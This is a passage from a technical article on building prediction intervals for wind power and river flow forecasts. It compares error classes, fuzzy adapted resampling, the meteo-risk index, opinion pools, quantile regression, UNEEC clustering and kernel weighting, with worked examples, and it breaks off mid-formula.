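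This removes the impossible values, but the resulting one-in-three chance of no output depends on how far production fell short of forecasts of 14% and 17%, not on how often the farm produces nothing when the forecast is 4%. Errors taken from higher forecasts may also explain why adapted resampling placed the low quantiles too close to zero for the lowest forecasts at Klim.

### Scaling the errors instead

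Dividing each error by the spread at its forecast level, as described in the previous section, lets us pool all the errors. The errors in the low, medium and high classes have standard deviations of 7.1, 16.9 and 14.2 points. The third smallest of the 27 scaled errors is −1.26 and the third largest is +1.18. Multiplying these by the standard deviation at the new forecast's level gives the intervals in the last column.

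| Forecast | One pool (79%) | Three classes (80%) | One pool of scaled errors (79%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | −7% to 28% | 3% to 28% | 3% to 20% |
| 40% | 21% to 56% | 13% to 68% | 19% to 60% |
| 80% | 61% to 96% | 49% to 96% | 62% to 97% |

Scaling makes the interval narrower at the low forecast than at the other two, but it loses the skew. The largest scaled errors are +2.25 in the low class and −2.18 in the high class, which largely offset each other when pooled. The interval at 12% therefore ends well below the highest outcome the low class suggests, and the interval at 80% does not extend low enough.

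If the errors have the same shape at every level, scaling is the better method, because a pool of 27 errors can support an interval with up to 93% coverage, while nine errors in a class can support at most 80%. If the forecaster also estimates the spread as a smooth curve, the interval has no jumps.

But the spread has to be estimated, and an estimate that is too high can make the intervals too wide. Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, simulated forecasts from 150 observations with varying error spread. Coverage was close to nominal with and without scaling, but the scaled intervals were wider when the variance estimate was conservative. In a second simulation, based on forecasts of stock market returns, scaling required estimating fewer extra parameters and did not widen the intervals much.

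Mauch and colleagues handle the skew by transforming the data. They put both the forecasts and the outcomes on the logit scale and fit a joint normal distribution, which needs only five numbers: two means, two standard deviations and a correlation. Fitting a beta distribution in each of 50 classes would take 100. With their values for the day-ahead forecasts in Texas, the 90% interval is:

- 1% to 26% for a forecast of 5%
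- 14% to 82% for a forecast of 50%
- 35% to 94% for a forecast of 80%

These intervals also correct for bias. The median outcome is 74% of capacity for a forecast of 80%, and 6% for a forecast of 5%.

The intervals from this model were reasonably close to those from past errors whose forecasts fell within a moving window 10 points wide. Total output over a region as large as Texas is rarely zero, so the logit scale causes less trouble there than at a single farm. In the Midwest, output rarely reached 80% of capacity, so neither method's intervals could be checked for forecasts near full capacity.

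Forecasters can also combine scaling with classes. *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* divides errors by their predicted spread, treats the upper and lower tails separately, and sets separate bounds for each class. In its tests, the method needed all three parts.

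## Blending error classes with fuzzy membership

Fuzzy sets have gradual edges, so they avoid the jumps that sharp class edges cause. A forecast near the boundary between two classes belongs partly to both, and its membership in each is a number from 0 to 1. Pinson and Kariniotakis used fuzzy sets in their 2004 method, and their 2010 paper gives a full rule for blending errors from several classes.

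### The 2004 version

Pinson and Kariniotakis (2004) sorted errors into three classes of predicted power. They also divided predicted wind speed into two zones, one with no risk of a shutdown and one close to or above the cut-off speed. The cut-off zone took priority over the power classes.

For a 95% interval, the forecaster takes the N past errors for the right lead time and class (12 days of them in the paper's test) and follows three steps:

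1. Draw N errors at random from the sample, with replacement.
2. Sort them and note the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles.
3. Repeat this many times and average each of the two quantiles.

The paper's steps estimate quantiles of the errors, which are what an operator needs, although the paper treats the result as an interval for a mean. To get an interval for the mean, the forecaster would have to change the second step to average each resample and then take the quantiles of those averages.

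The steps in the 2004 paper use one class at a time. The classes are fuzzy sets, but the paper gives no rule for combining the errors of two classes where they overlap.

### The weather-stability index

Errors also depend on how predictable the weather is. In 2004, Pinson and Kariniotakis compared the power output of Irish wind farms with wind speeds forecast by the Hirlam weather model. Over 100-hour windows, the correlation was usually around 0.8, but it ranged from −0.4 to 0.92.

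Hirlam issued a new 48-hour forecast every six hours, so the forecaster always had the latest forecast and older ones for the same coming hours. If the weather is stable, these should agree. The paper's meteo-risk index (MRI) measures weather stability by how much these forecasts differ over the next 24 hours.

The distance between two forecasts is the square root of their average squared difference in wind speed over the 24 hours. The index is a weighted average of the distances from the latest forecast to the older ones:

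MRI = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃,

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances to the forecasts issued 6, 12 and 18 hours earlier. The weights add up to 1, and more recent forecasts get more weight. Suppose the distances are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres per second and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The index is then 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.85. In the paper's examples, a stable situation had an index of 0.3 and an unstable one 2.9.

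The average size of the power forecast errors rose roughly in a straight line with the index:

e = e₀ + s × MRI,

where e₀ is the part of the error that does not depend on the index and s is the slope. The ratio of this expected error to the overall average error gives a factor for scaling the interval. At an index of 0.5, the interval for the next 24 hours becomes almost 20% narrower, so a width of 40 points shrinks to about 32.

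The method narrows intervals but, by design, never widens them. In a one-year test at five Irish farms, the index allowed narrowing 64 to 69% of the time, by an average of 7 to 11%. For intervals with a nominal coverage of 85%, the narrowing reduced observed coverage by 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the farm.

The index carried some information. If the errors had been normal and unrelated to it, the same amount of narrowing would have lowered coverage by about 2 to 3.4 points, and the actual drop was smaller at every farm. But a rule that only narrows intervals will normally lower coverage. Past errors come from both stable and unstable weather, so intervals built from their quantiles are too wide in stable weather and too narrow in unstable weather. Narrowing corrects only the excess width, so the intervals stay too narrow in unstable weather, when the risk is highest.

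The index also served as a warning signal. The table shows how often errors at the five farms exceeded the average error and how often they exceeded twice the average.

| Index | Error above average | Error more than twice the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 36% | 3% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 51% | 8% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 62% | 10% |
| 1.5 to 1.75 | 67% | 12% |
| 1.75 to 2 | 75% | 17% |

An operator who sees an index of 1.8 could hold more reserve or offer the market the lower bound of the interval instead of the point forecast.

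*On-line adaptation of confidence intervals based on weather stability* (Pinson and Kariniotakis, 2004) applied the narrowing to nine Irish farms and to three years of data from a Danish one. *Uncertainty of short-term Wind Power Forecasts* (Kariniotakis and Pinson, 2004) added a second index, which measures the spread of the power forecasts instead of the weather forecasts. Risk indices, which the 2010 method does not use, then became a separate line of work that Pinson, Nielsen and colleagues continued in *Skill forecasting from ensemble predictions of wind power*.

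### Membership functions and weights

Adapted resampling, as Pinson and Kariniotakis described it in 2010, starts from the separate error collections of the previous section, each holding the latest n errors. The forecaster applies the fuzzy sets when looking up errors for a new forecast. An error from a forecast of 19% is stored only in the low class, but a new forecast of 19% can draw on both the low and medium classes.

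Each fuzzy set has a trapezoidal membership function. Membership rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, stays at 1 across the middle of the class and falls in a straight line back to 0. For the three classes of the earlier example, with edges at 20% and 60% of capacity, the forecaster might choose these functions:

- Low: 1 up to a forecast of 15%, then falling to 0 at 25%.
- Medium: rising from 0 at 15% to 1 at 25%, then falling from 1 at 55% to 0 at 65%.
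- High: rising from 0 at 55% to 1 at 65%, then staying at 1.

A forecast of 22% has a membership of (25 − 22)/10 = 0.3 in the low class and (22 − 15)/10 = 0.7 in the medium class.

If the classes depend on several variables, the membership in a combined class is the product of the memberships for each variable. Take a forecast of 62% of capacity, which is 0.3 medium and 0.7 high, with a predicted wind speed whose membership is 0.2 in the cut-off zone and 0.8 in the ordinary zone. The four combined classes have these memberships:

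| | Ordinary wind speed (0.8) | Cut-off zone (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium power (0.3) | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| High power (0.7) | 0.56 | 0.14 |

The weight of a class is its membership divided by the sum of the memberships in all classes. In this example the memberships add up to 1, so they are also the weights. If the sets sloped differently and a forecast had memberships of 0.4 and 0.8 in two classes, the weights would be 1/3 and 2/3.

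Pinson and Kariniotakis express this as fuzzy rules, such as "if predicted power is medium and predicted wind speed is ordinary, then the error follows the distribution of past errors in that class". Three power classes and two wind speed zones give six rules, and the final error distribution is the weighted average of the rules' distributions.

### The resampling steps

With the weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the forecaster calculates the interval as follows:

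1. Draw wᵢ × n errors at random, with replacement, from each class i. Together they form one resample of n errors.
2. Find the quantiles of the resample for the lower and upper bounds.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until there are B resamples, and average each quantile over them.
4. Add the averaged quantiles to the point forecast.
5. Move any probability below zero output to exactly zero, and any above capacity to exactly full capacity.

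At Klim, n was 300 and B was 50. For the forecast of 22%, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, each resample therefore contains 90 errors from the low class and 210 from the medium class.

Suppose the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 2 points in the low class and 10 in the medium class. The 95% quantile is the value that 15 of the 300 errors exceed. Almost all of these come from the medium class, where they are the highest 7.1% of the 210 errors, so the quantile is about 14.7 points. The 90% interval runs from 7.3% to 36.7% of capacity. The low class alone would give an interval of 18.7% to 25.3%, and the medium class alone would give 5.6% to 38.4%.

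The blended distribution also gives a probability of about 1% to outputs below zero. Step 5 turns this into a 1% chance that the farm produces nothing.

One set of resamples yields all the quantiles. Pinson and Kariniotakis calculated 18 quantiles at Klim, from 5% to 95% in steps of 5% except the median, which gives nine intervals with nominal coverage from 10% to 90%. A higher quantile can never be below a lower one, because both come from the same sorted resamples and averaging keeps their order.

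The method also works for a group of farms. The forecaster uses the errors of the group's total forecast, so there is no need to model how the errors of individual farms depend on one another. The 2010 paper reports that the grid operators of Northern Ireland and Australia used the method for single farms and for groups. It suggests scaling the intervals as if a farm's capacity had changed when turbines are down for maintenance or the operator has limited the farm's output.

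### Does resampling beat a linear opinion pool?

The classical way to combine probability distributions is the linear opinion pool, a weighted average of the distributions. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces it back at least to Stone in 1961. With weights of 0.3 for the low error class and 0.7 for the medium class, the pool is a mixture in which the next error comes from the low class with probability 0.3 and otherwise from the medium class.

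Pinson and Kariniotakis state that adapted resampling, their method, is better than the linear opinion pool for wind power. They say the pool treats the weights as probabilities, while adapted resampling treats them as each class's share of a representative sample. They cite Pinson's 2006 doctoral thesis as evidence. The 2010 paper itself compares adapted resampling only with quantile regression and with climatology, which gives every forecast the distribution of all past outcomes.

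The two methods have the same target. Let F̂ᵢ(x) be the share of past errors in class i that are at most x. Each error drawn from class i is at most x with probability F̂ᵢ(x), and the resample contains wᵢn such errors. The expected share of the whole resample that is at most x is therefore

(1/n) × Σ wᵢn F̂ᵢ(x) = Σ wᵢF̂ᵢ(x),

which is the linear opinion pool of the classes' empirical distributions. Any difference in the intervals must come from the finite size of the samples.

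One such difference, which hardly matters, is that adapted resampling always draws exactly 90 and 210 errors, while random draws from the pool would give varying numbers. In the example with standard deviations of 2 and 10, the 95% quantile of a single resample has a standard deviation of about 1.30 points if the numbers are fixed and 1.32 if they are random.

Averaging over resamples has a slightly larger effect. It smooths the quantile and, as the bootstrap section explained, pulls the outermost quantiles inwards. In the example, this shifts the 95% quantile by a few tenths of a point. Resampling also adds random noise of about 0.2 points when B is 50. Both effects are small compared with the uncertainty from the record, which is about 1.1 points with 300 independent errors in the medium class.

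Adapted resampling may have scored better in the thesis's data, but the argument above gives no reason to expect a consistent advantage with samples of 300. The forecaster can also compute the pool's quantiles without random draws, by giving each of the 300 low errors a weight of 0.3/300 and each of the 300 medium errors a weight of 0.7/300. The forecaster then sorts all 600 errors from smallest to largest and adds up their weights in that order. The 5% quantile is the error at which the total reaches 5%.

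### Mixtures and averaged quantiles

Another way to blend the classes is to average their quantiles. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* defines the linear opinion pool as the average of the probabilities at each value, and the Vincent average, or quantile average, as the average of the values at each probability.

For normal errors with standard deviations of 2 and 10, the 95% quantiles are 3.3 and 16.4. With equal weights, the average of these quantiles is 9.9, but the 95% quantile of the mixture is 12.8. About 10% of the errors in the wide class and practically none in the narrow class exceed 12.8, so about 5% of all errors do.

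Adapted resampling also averages quantiles, but each resample contains errors from both classes, so the average estimates the mixture's quantile, 12.8, rather than 9.9.

| Weight of the wide class | 95% quantile of the mixture | Average of the 95% quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.3 | 9.7 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 12.8 | 9.9 |
| 0.7 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 16.4 | 16.4 |

The quantile average rises linearly with the weight of the wide class, while the mixture's quantile rises slowly at first and then jumps from 4.2 to 9.7 as that weight goes from 0.1 to 0.3. So even with gradual class edges, an interval from a mixture can widen abruptly over a short range of forecasts.

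The mixture is right if the farm will be in one of two situations and the forecaster doesn't know which. Near the cut-off speed, for example, a farm may run at about 98% of capacity or stand still. If both are equally likely, the mixture's 10% quantile is zero and its 90% quantile is 98%. The quantile average puts both quantiles at 49%, an output the farm will almost certainly not produce.

The quantile average is right if the error distribution changes gradually between the classes and keeps its shape. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that quantile averaging preserves the shape when the distributions differ only in position and scale. For two normal distributions that share a mean and have standard deviations of 2 and 10, the equally weighted quantile average is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6. Their equally weighted mixture has a standard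 deviation of 7.2, a sharp peak and heavy tails.

The next table shows what happens at a class edge, with equal weights, when the forecaster uses the wrong one.

| Nominal coverage | Interval from the mixture | Its coverage if the errors are normal with standard deviation 6 | Interval from averaged quantiles | Its coverage if the errors follow the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±2.6 | 33% | ±4.0 | 64% |
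| 90% | ±12.8 | 97% | ±9.9 | 84% |

If the true errors are normal, the mixture's interval is too narrow at 50% and too wide at 90%.

Research on combining several forecasts of the same outcome has found similar problems. *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* uses quantile averaging because mixing already well-calibrated distributions gave a result that was too wide. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that a linear pool of realistic forecasts is underconfident, and more so when the forecasts disagree more. It also shows that quantile averaging is better calibrated but still not fully reliable.

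If the individual distributions are too narrow, averaging their quantiles can give a distribution that is also too narrow. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) describes this problem and proposes a method that lies between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) offers another option, the beta-transformed linear pool, which applies a further function to the pool's probabilities and can correct its spread.

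These results do not carry over directly to error classes, because the low and medium classes describe errors made at other forecast levels rather than giving rival forecasts of the same outcome. The quantile average is the more natural choice for predicted power, where the spread changes gradually, but the mixture is better for the cut-off zone. Adapted resampling uses the mixture for both.

### How much blending helps at a class edge

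When neighbouring classes are more alike, the choice between the two methods matters less. Take the earlier example in which errors are normal and their standard deviation rises steadily from 2 points at a forecast of zero to 10 points at a forecast of 40%. Suppose there are two classes with an edge at 20%, plenty of past errors, and forecasts spread evenly over the range. The weights change in a straight line between the class centres, 10% and 30%. The 90% intervals then have these coverages:

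| Forecast | Separate classes | Mixture | Averaged quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| just below 20% | 75% | 92% | 91% |
| just above 20% | 97% | 92% | 91% |
| 25% | 94% | 92% | 90% |

With separate classes, coverage is 75% on one side of the class edge and 97% on the other. Both kinds of blending remove nearly all of that error. Blending doesn't help at the ends of the range, where only one class has weight. At a forecast of 40%, coverage is 82% with any of the three methods.

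Most of the benefit comes from interpolation. The memberships are weights that change smoothly with the forecast, and a forecaster could calculate the same weights without fuzzy logic. The weights are still coarse. For a forecast of 21%, an old error from a forecast of 1% counts as much as one from a forecast of 19%, because both are in the low class. The resampling option in Randahl and colleagues' package avoids this by weighting each error by how close its own forecast was to the new one.

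### Expert judgment and coverage

Fuzzy sets also let forecasters use expert knowledge to choose which variables matter, where the classes begin and end, and how widely they overlap. Pinson and Kariniotakis think these classes can only come from a thorough analysis of how the errors arise. For example, the shape of the power curve suggests separate classes for its flat and steep parts, and the cut-off speed suggests a separate zone for high winds. Expert knowledge is useful when some situations are too rare to identify the right classes from the data.

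But the forecaster chooses the memberships rather than estimating them as probabilities from data, so the same past errors can give different intervals. In the example with standard deviations of 2 and 10, a forecast of 22% has a membership of 0.3 in the low class if the overlap runs from 15% to 25%. If it runs from 10% to 30%, the membership is 0.4, and the 95% quantile of the errors falls from 14.7 to 13.8 points.

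Blending also loses the exact coverage that the rank formula gives for a single class, which requires the next error to be exchangeable with the past ones. An error at a forecast of 22% may be larger than is typical of the low class and smaller than is typical of the medium class, in which case it is exchangeable with neither. Drawing 30% of the errors from one class and 70% from the other doesn't make it exchangeable with the combined sample. The interval has the nominal coverage only if the true error distribution at 22% equals that mixture, and the fuzzy rules rely on this match without testing it.

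## Quantile regression and classes learned from data

Forecasters who group errors into classes must choose the class edges and, if the classes are fuzzy, also how much they overlap. Quantile regression needs neither choice, because it fits a curve that gives a chosen quantile at every forecast level. Other methods keep the classes but derive them from the data.

### The quantile loss

A model that minimizes squared error estimates a mean. To estimate a quantile, the forecaster minimizes the quantile loss instead. For the quantile with proportion τ, a candidate value q and an observed value y, the loss is

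- τ(y − q) if y is above q
- (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q.

For the 75% quantile, every point by which an observation exceeds q costs 0.75, and every point by which it falls short costs 0.25. The ten wind power errors in the first table, from smallest to largest, are −25, −8, −4, −3, −3, −2, −1, 8, 13 and 25. Four candidates for their 75% quantile have these losses:

| Candidate q | Loss from errors above q | Loss from errors below q | Total |
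|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 36.75 | 9.75 | 46.5 |
| 8 | 16.5 | 25.5 | 42 |
| 13 | 9 | 35.5 | 44.5 |
| 25 | 0 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

The total loss is lowest at q = 8, the eighth smallest error. Raising q by one point adds 0.25 to the loss for each error below q and removes 0.75 for each error above it. When q is between −1 and 8, seven errors are below it and three above, so raising q adds 1.75 and removes 2.25, and the total falls. When q is between 8 and 13, eight errors are below it and two above, so raising q adds 2 and removes 1.5, and the total rises. In a long record, the two effects balance when (1 − τ) times the share of errors below q equals τ times the share above, which happens when the share below is τ.

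### Curves instead of classes

In 1978, Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett let the quantile depend on other variables. In the simplest version, the quantile of the outcome is a straight line in the forecast, a + bŷ. The forecaster chooses a and b separately for each quantile to minimize the total loss over past forecasts.

A straight line fits the quantiles of wind power errors poorly, because the errors are small at both ends of the forecast range and large in the middle. In 2006, Nielsen, Madsen and Nielsen instead used splines to add quantiles to an existing wind power forecasting system. A spline is a curve made of simple pieces that meet at points called knots. With straight pieces, the 95% quantile of the errors might be 5 percentage points at a forecast of zero, 20 points at 20% of capacity and 30 points at 50%. At a forecast of 35%, halfway between 20% and 50%, the quantile is then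 25 points, so the upper bound is 35 + 25 = 60% of capacity. The bound doesn't jump at 20%, as it would if 20% were a class edge. Wind power models usually use cubic pieces, which also remove the corners at the knots.

Any such spline is a sum of fixed curves b₁, b₂ and so on, each multiplied by a coefficient:

q(ŷ) = α + β₁b₁(ŷ) + β₂b₂(ŷ) + … + βₖbₖ(ŷ).

Only the coefficients are unknown, and they enter linearly, so linear programming can find the values that minimize the loss. If the fixed curves are steps, one for each class, the fitted value in each class is exactly the quantile of that class's errors. Sorting errors into classes and taking the quantile of each is therefore a special case of quantile regression.

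### Updating the curve

Madsen, Møller and colleagues argue in *Improved Wind Power Prediction* (2007) that the quantile regression coefficients should change over time because the distribution of wind power errors probably does. New measurements often arrive every 15 minutes, and solving the whole regression problem again each time wastes computation. *Time-adaptive quantile regression* (Møller, Nielsen and Madsen, 2008) gives a faster method.

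Their algorithm uses the fact that there is a best-fitting curve with K coefficients that passes exactly through K of the past observations. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm starts from the K observations of the old solution and exchanges them for others, one at a time, while this lowers the loss. The new solution is usually close to the old one.

The forecaster must also decide which old errors to drop. A plain sliding window would fill up with errors from low forecasts during calm weather. Møller, Nielsen and Madsen (2007), in *Combined Forecast and Quantile Regression*, therefore divided the forecast range into bins at the knots of the spline and kept the latest 300 observations in each, using the bins only to decide which observations to drop.

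They tested the method at Klim on 7,272 hourly forecasts from 2003, with lead times of 1 to 24 hours. The table compares fixed and updated curves for the 25% and 75% quantiles, with predicted power as the only input.

| | Fixed curves | Updated curves |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes below the 25% quantile | 21.6% | 22.0% |
| Outcomes below the 75% quantile | 73.6% | 73.4% |
| Average width of the 50% interval | 2,333 kW | 2,158 kW |
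| Total quantile loss | 1,011.6 | 1,000.6 |

Updating made the intervals 7.5% narrower with almost the same coverage, but it lowered the loss by only 1%. Nearly all of that reduction came from the 75% quantile. In most of the models with more inputs, updating slightly increased the loss for the 25% quantile. On the wind power data in the 2008 paper, the updated model was better on every measure.

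With fixed curves, the share of outcomes below a quantile was far from nominal at some forecast levels. As with the other methods in this article, these deviations were not visible in the overall shares. Updating the curves reduced Møller and colleagues' measure of the deviation from 0.069 to 0.037.

The same study tested other inputs to improve the intervals. The Klim forecast combined three power forecasts, each from a different weather model. An index of how much the three disagreed, similar in purpose to the meteo-risk index, lowered the loss by 0.1% at best, and lead time did not help either. Using each forecast's difference from the combined forecast as a separate input lowered the loss by 1.7%, but 29% of outcomes then fell below the 25% quantile. The study compared more than 30 models on the same test data, so part of the best model's lead is probably luck. According to Madsen and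 colleagues, predicted power is the most important variable for predicting uncertainty.

### Crossing quantiles and thin data

Because each quantile has its own curve, a lower quantile can lie above a higher one. Suppose the 25% quantile of output is 1 + 0.8ŷ and the 75% quantile is 0.5 + 1.1ŷ, in percent of capacity. At a forecast of 1%, the lower bound is 1.8% and the upper bound is 1.6%. Two lines that are not parallel always cross somewhere, but this is a problem only if they cross within the range of the forecasts.

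At Klim, the fixed quantile curves that used only predicted power crossed for 71 of about 3,600 test forecasts, by at most 1.2 kW on a 21-megawatt farm. Crossing was worse in richer models. When Møller and colleagues used splines for the differences between forecasts, the lower quantile was 2,847 kW above the upper one in one case. The data contained few large differences, so they barely constrained the curves in that region. Limiting each difference to the range between its 5% and 95% quantiles reduced the worst crossing to about 50 kW.

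Forecasters have several repairs:

- They can sort the quantiles at each forecast, which in the example gives a lower bound of 1.6% and an upper bound of 1.8%. Sorting two crossed quantiles lowers their combined loss by the size of the crossing times the difference between their proportions, here 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, whatever the outcome. It therefore never makes the forecast worse by this measure.
- They can fit all the quantiles together, with the condition that they must not cross. Bondell, Reich and Wang published a method for this in 2010.
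- They can replace the quantiles with a fixed distribution wherever the curves would cross. Weerts and colleagues did this for British flood forecasts in 2011.

López López and colleagues (2014) compared four versions of quantile regression on the upper River Severn, including one that prevents the quantiles from crossing. None improved both reliability and sharpness, and their scores were very similar. How crossings are repaired therefore seems to matter little when they are small.

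Quantile estimates are unreliable where data are sparse, even after crossing is repaired. The 300 observations in a bin include only about 15 above the 95% quantile and three above the 99% quantile. The fitted curve passes exactly through some of the observations, so a single one can determine its height where there are few others. At Klim, the gap between the 25% and 75% quantiles at high forecasts was much larger with 5 spline coefficients than with 10, and there were too few high forecasts to tell which was right.

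A forecaster can use quantile regression between, say, the 5% and 95% quantiles and a formula for the tails beyond them. Jónsson, Pinson and colleagues use the updated quantile curves as one part of such a semi-parametric distribution in *Predictive densities for day-ahead electricity prices using time-adaptive quantile regression*.

### Clusters in place of hand-drawn classes

A forecaster who prefers classes can let an algorithm find them. Solomatine and Shrestha (2009), in *A novel method to estimate model uncertainty using machine learning techniques*, did this for a model that predicts river flow from rainfall. Their method, UNEEC (uncertainty estimation based on local errors and clustering), has five steps:

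1. Choose input variables that are related to the errors, such as recent rainfall and flow.
2. Group the past cases into clusters with similar inputs, using fuzzy c-means. This algorithm gives each case a membership in every cluster, and the memberships add up to 1.
3. In each cluster, sort the errors from smallest to largest and add up their memberships in that order. The τ quantile is the error at which the running total reaches a share τ of the cluster's total membership. (The published formula stops one error earlier, which hardly matters in a long record.)
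4. For each past case, average the clusters' quantiles, with the case's memberships as weights.
5. Train a machine learning model to predict these averages from the inputs. For a new forecast, the model gives the quantiles directly.

Suppose a cluster of flood situations has five errors, −6, −2, +1, +4 and +10, with memberships of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1. The memberships add up to 2.5, and their running total reaches half of that, 1.25, at +4. The cluster's median error is therefore +4, although the ordinary median is +1. Adapted resampling does not weight past errors in this way, because it stores each one in a single class and uses memberships only for the new forecast.

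In fuzzy c-means, a case's membership in a cluster is proportional to (1/d)^(2/(m−1)), where d is its distance from the cluster's centre and m is a fuzziness parameter greater than 1. If a case is 2 units from one centre and 3 from another, its memberships are 0.69 and 0.31 when m is 2, but 0.98 and 0.02 when m is 1.2. The forecaster no longer draws the sets by hand but still chooses m, the inputs and the number of clusters.

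The clustering also uses only the inputs, not the errors, so it may separate situations that have the same error distribution because their weather differs, or group situations whose error distributions differ. Solomatine and Shrestha call the assumption that error distributions differ between clusters a strong one, and they recommend testing it first. They also suggest taking the errors from data not used to calibrate the flow model, if there is enough of it.

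Zarnani and Musilek (2013), in *Modeling Forecast Uncertainty Using Fuzzy Clustering*, applied the idea to weather forecasts. They considered hand-made classes, such as Pinson and Kariniotakis's, a major weakness. They used about 51,000 hourly temperature forecasts for two stations in British Columbia and tested each of three years with intervals built from the other two. The table shows the best version of each kind for a nominal coverage of 95%. K-means clustering assigns each case to a single cluster.

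| Classes | Number | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy clusters | 45 | 94.9% | 10.6 °C |
| K-means clusters | 50 | 95.0% | 10.8 °C |
| Calendar months | 12 | 95.1% | 12.2 °C |
| One pool (normal distribution) | 1 | 94.8% | 12.2 °C |

Clustering made the intervals 13% narrower than monthly classes at almost the same coverage. Fuzzy edges added very little, as expected with m = 1.2, which makes the clusters nearly sharp. The study chose the best versions by ranking well over a thousand on the same data, so a difference of 0.2 °C could be chance. Monthly classes are also a weak baseline, and the study did not test classes that an expert had drawn by forecast level, so it does not show that clusters are better than those.

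### UNEEC and quantile regression on rivers

*Estimation of predictive hydrologic uncertainty using the quantile regression and UNEEC methods* (Dogulu, López López and colleagues, 2015) compared the two methods on four British catchments. Quantile regression fitted one straight line per quantile, with the forecast as the only input and a condition that kept the lines from crossing. UNEEC used five or six clusters and more inputs, including recent flow and rainfall in one catchment and groundwater, soil moisture and water level in the other three. It did not use the current forecast. The comparison is therefore between two sets of inputs as well as two methods.

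The first catchment is the Brue in south-west England, with hourly flow forecasts one hour ahead. The table shows the results, with widths in cubic metres per second.

| Data | Nominal coverage | UNEEC coverage | Quantile regression coverage | UNEEC width | Quantile regression width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90% | 91.2% | 90.0% | 1.58 | 1.69 |
| New data | 90% | 88.3% | 82.3% | 1.37 | 1.39 |
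| New data | 50% | 30.3% | 32.8% | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Highest flood peak | 90% | 57.1% | 62.8% | 2.86 | 3.47 |

UNEEC's 90% intervals did better on new data, but the 50% intervals of both methods covered less than a third of outcomes. Around the highest peak, both methods' 90% intervals missed about two outcomes in five. Checking only the training data would not have revealed any of these results.

Results by cluster in the training data are less favourable to UNEEC. In the cluster with high flow and heavy rain, its 90% intervals covered 74.7% of outcomes, against 90.4% for quantile regression, whose intervals were 59% wider. That cluster contained only 83 hours, while the one with low flow and little rain contained 5,447. If each low-flow hour had a membership of just 0.02 in the high-flow cluster, together they would count for 109 hours, more than the high-flow hours. Small errors from low-flow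 hours may therefore have filled the high-flow cluster. Averaging the quantiles over clusters would narrow the intervals further.

On three tributaries of the upper Severn, the forecasts covered lead times of 1 to 24 hours, and Dogulu and colleagues fitted the methods to three years of data and tested them on the next three. Both methods covered close to 90% of outcomes overall. Differences appeared at medium water levels, where the 90% intervals performed as follows:

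| Catchment | UNEEC coverage | Quantile regression coverage | UNEEC width | Quantile regression width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeaton | 82.6% | 86.5% | 2.1 cm | 3.0 cm |
| Llanyblodwel | 89.6% | 93.5% | 13.8 cm | 16.8 cm |
| Llanerfyl | 84.9% | 85.1% | 41.6 cm | 55.7 cm |

At Llanerfyl, UNEEC had the same coverage as quantile regression with intervals a quarter narrower. Llanerfyl is the smallest of the three catchments and the quickest to respond to rain, so information about the state of the ground probably adds more to the forecast there. At Yeaton, UNEEC's intervals were narrower but covered fewer outcomes, so neither method was clearly better. At Llanyblodwel, in the training data with the lowest water and groundwater levels, UNEEC's intervals were 70% wider than those of quantile regression and covered 93% of outcomes instead of 89%.

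Dogulu and colleagues recommend both methods for flood forecasting and note that quantile regression is easier to set up. Solomatine and Shrestha's earlier comparison, on the Bagmati river in Nepal, favoured UNEEC, but they had developed UNEEC themselves, and their version of quantile regression did not prevent the estimated quantiles from crossing.

The study also tested whether errors within a cluster are normal. In the Brue catchment, errors pooled over all hours had far heavier tails than a normal distribution, but errors within each cluster were close to normal. This is the mixing effect described earlier, in which pooling errors with different spreads produces heavy tails. At Llanyblodwel, however, the errors were far from normal in five of the six clusters, so sorting errors into clusters doesn't always justify a Gaussian interval.

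### Weighting every past outcome by distance

Conditional kernel density estimation uses no classes. It weights each past outcome by how close its forecast was to the new forecast, using a function called a kernel, and the weights add up to 1.

In this example, a new forecast is 21% of capacity and four past forecasts are 1%, 15%, 19% and 24%. With a triangular kernel and a bandwidth of 10 points, a past forecast's weight falls linearly from 1 at distance zero to 0 at a distance of 10 points or more. The four raw weights are 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7, which become 0, 0.21, 0.42 and 0.37 when divided by their sum. The kernel leaves out the 1% forecast and gives the most weight to the 19% forecast, whereas fuzzy classes treat the two alike.

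The bandwidth works like the class width and involves the same trade-off. A forecaster can choose it by minimizing the quantile loss on held-out data. The nearest-neighbour method from the earlier section is similar, but its bandwidth grows where forecasts are rare. Local quantile regression, which John Bremnes applied to wind power in 2004, fits a quantile line at each point and gives nearby observations more weight.

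Most versions use a second kernel to spread each past outcome over a small range, which gives a smooth distribution. An ordinary bell-shaped kernel would put some probability on output below zero. *Time-adaptive quantile-copula for wind power probabilistic forecasting* (Bessa, Miranda and colleagues, 2011) uses kernels from the beta distribution, which stay between zero and full capacity. For wind direction it uses a circular kernel, so that 350° and 10° count as 20° apart.

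The weights are also unstable where there are almost no past forecasts, because the forecaster then divides by a sum close to zero. Bessa and colleagues avoid the division with a copula, which describes how the ranks of two variables depend on each other. The density of the outcome y given the forecast x is

f(y | x) = f(y) × c(u, v),

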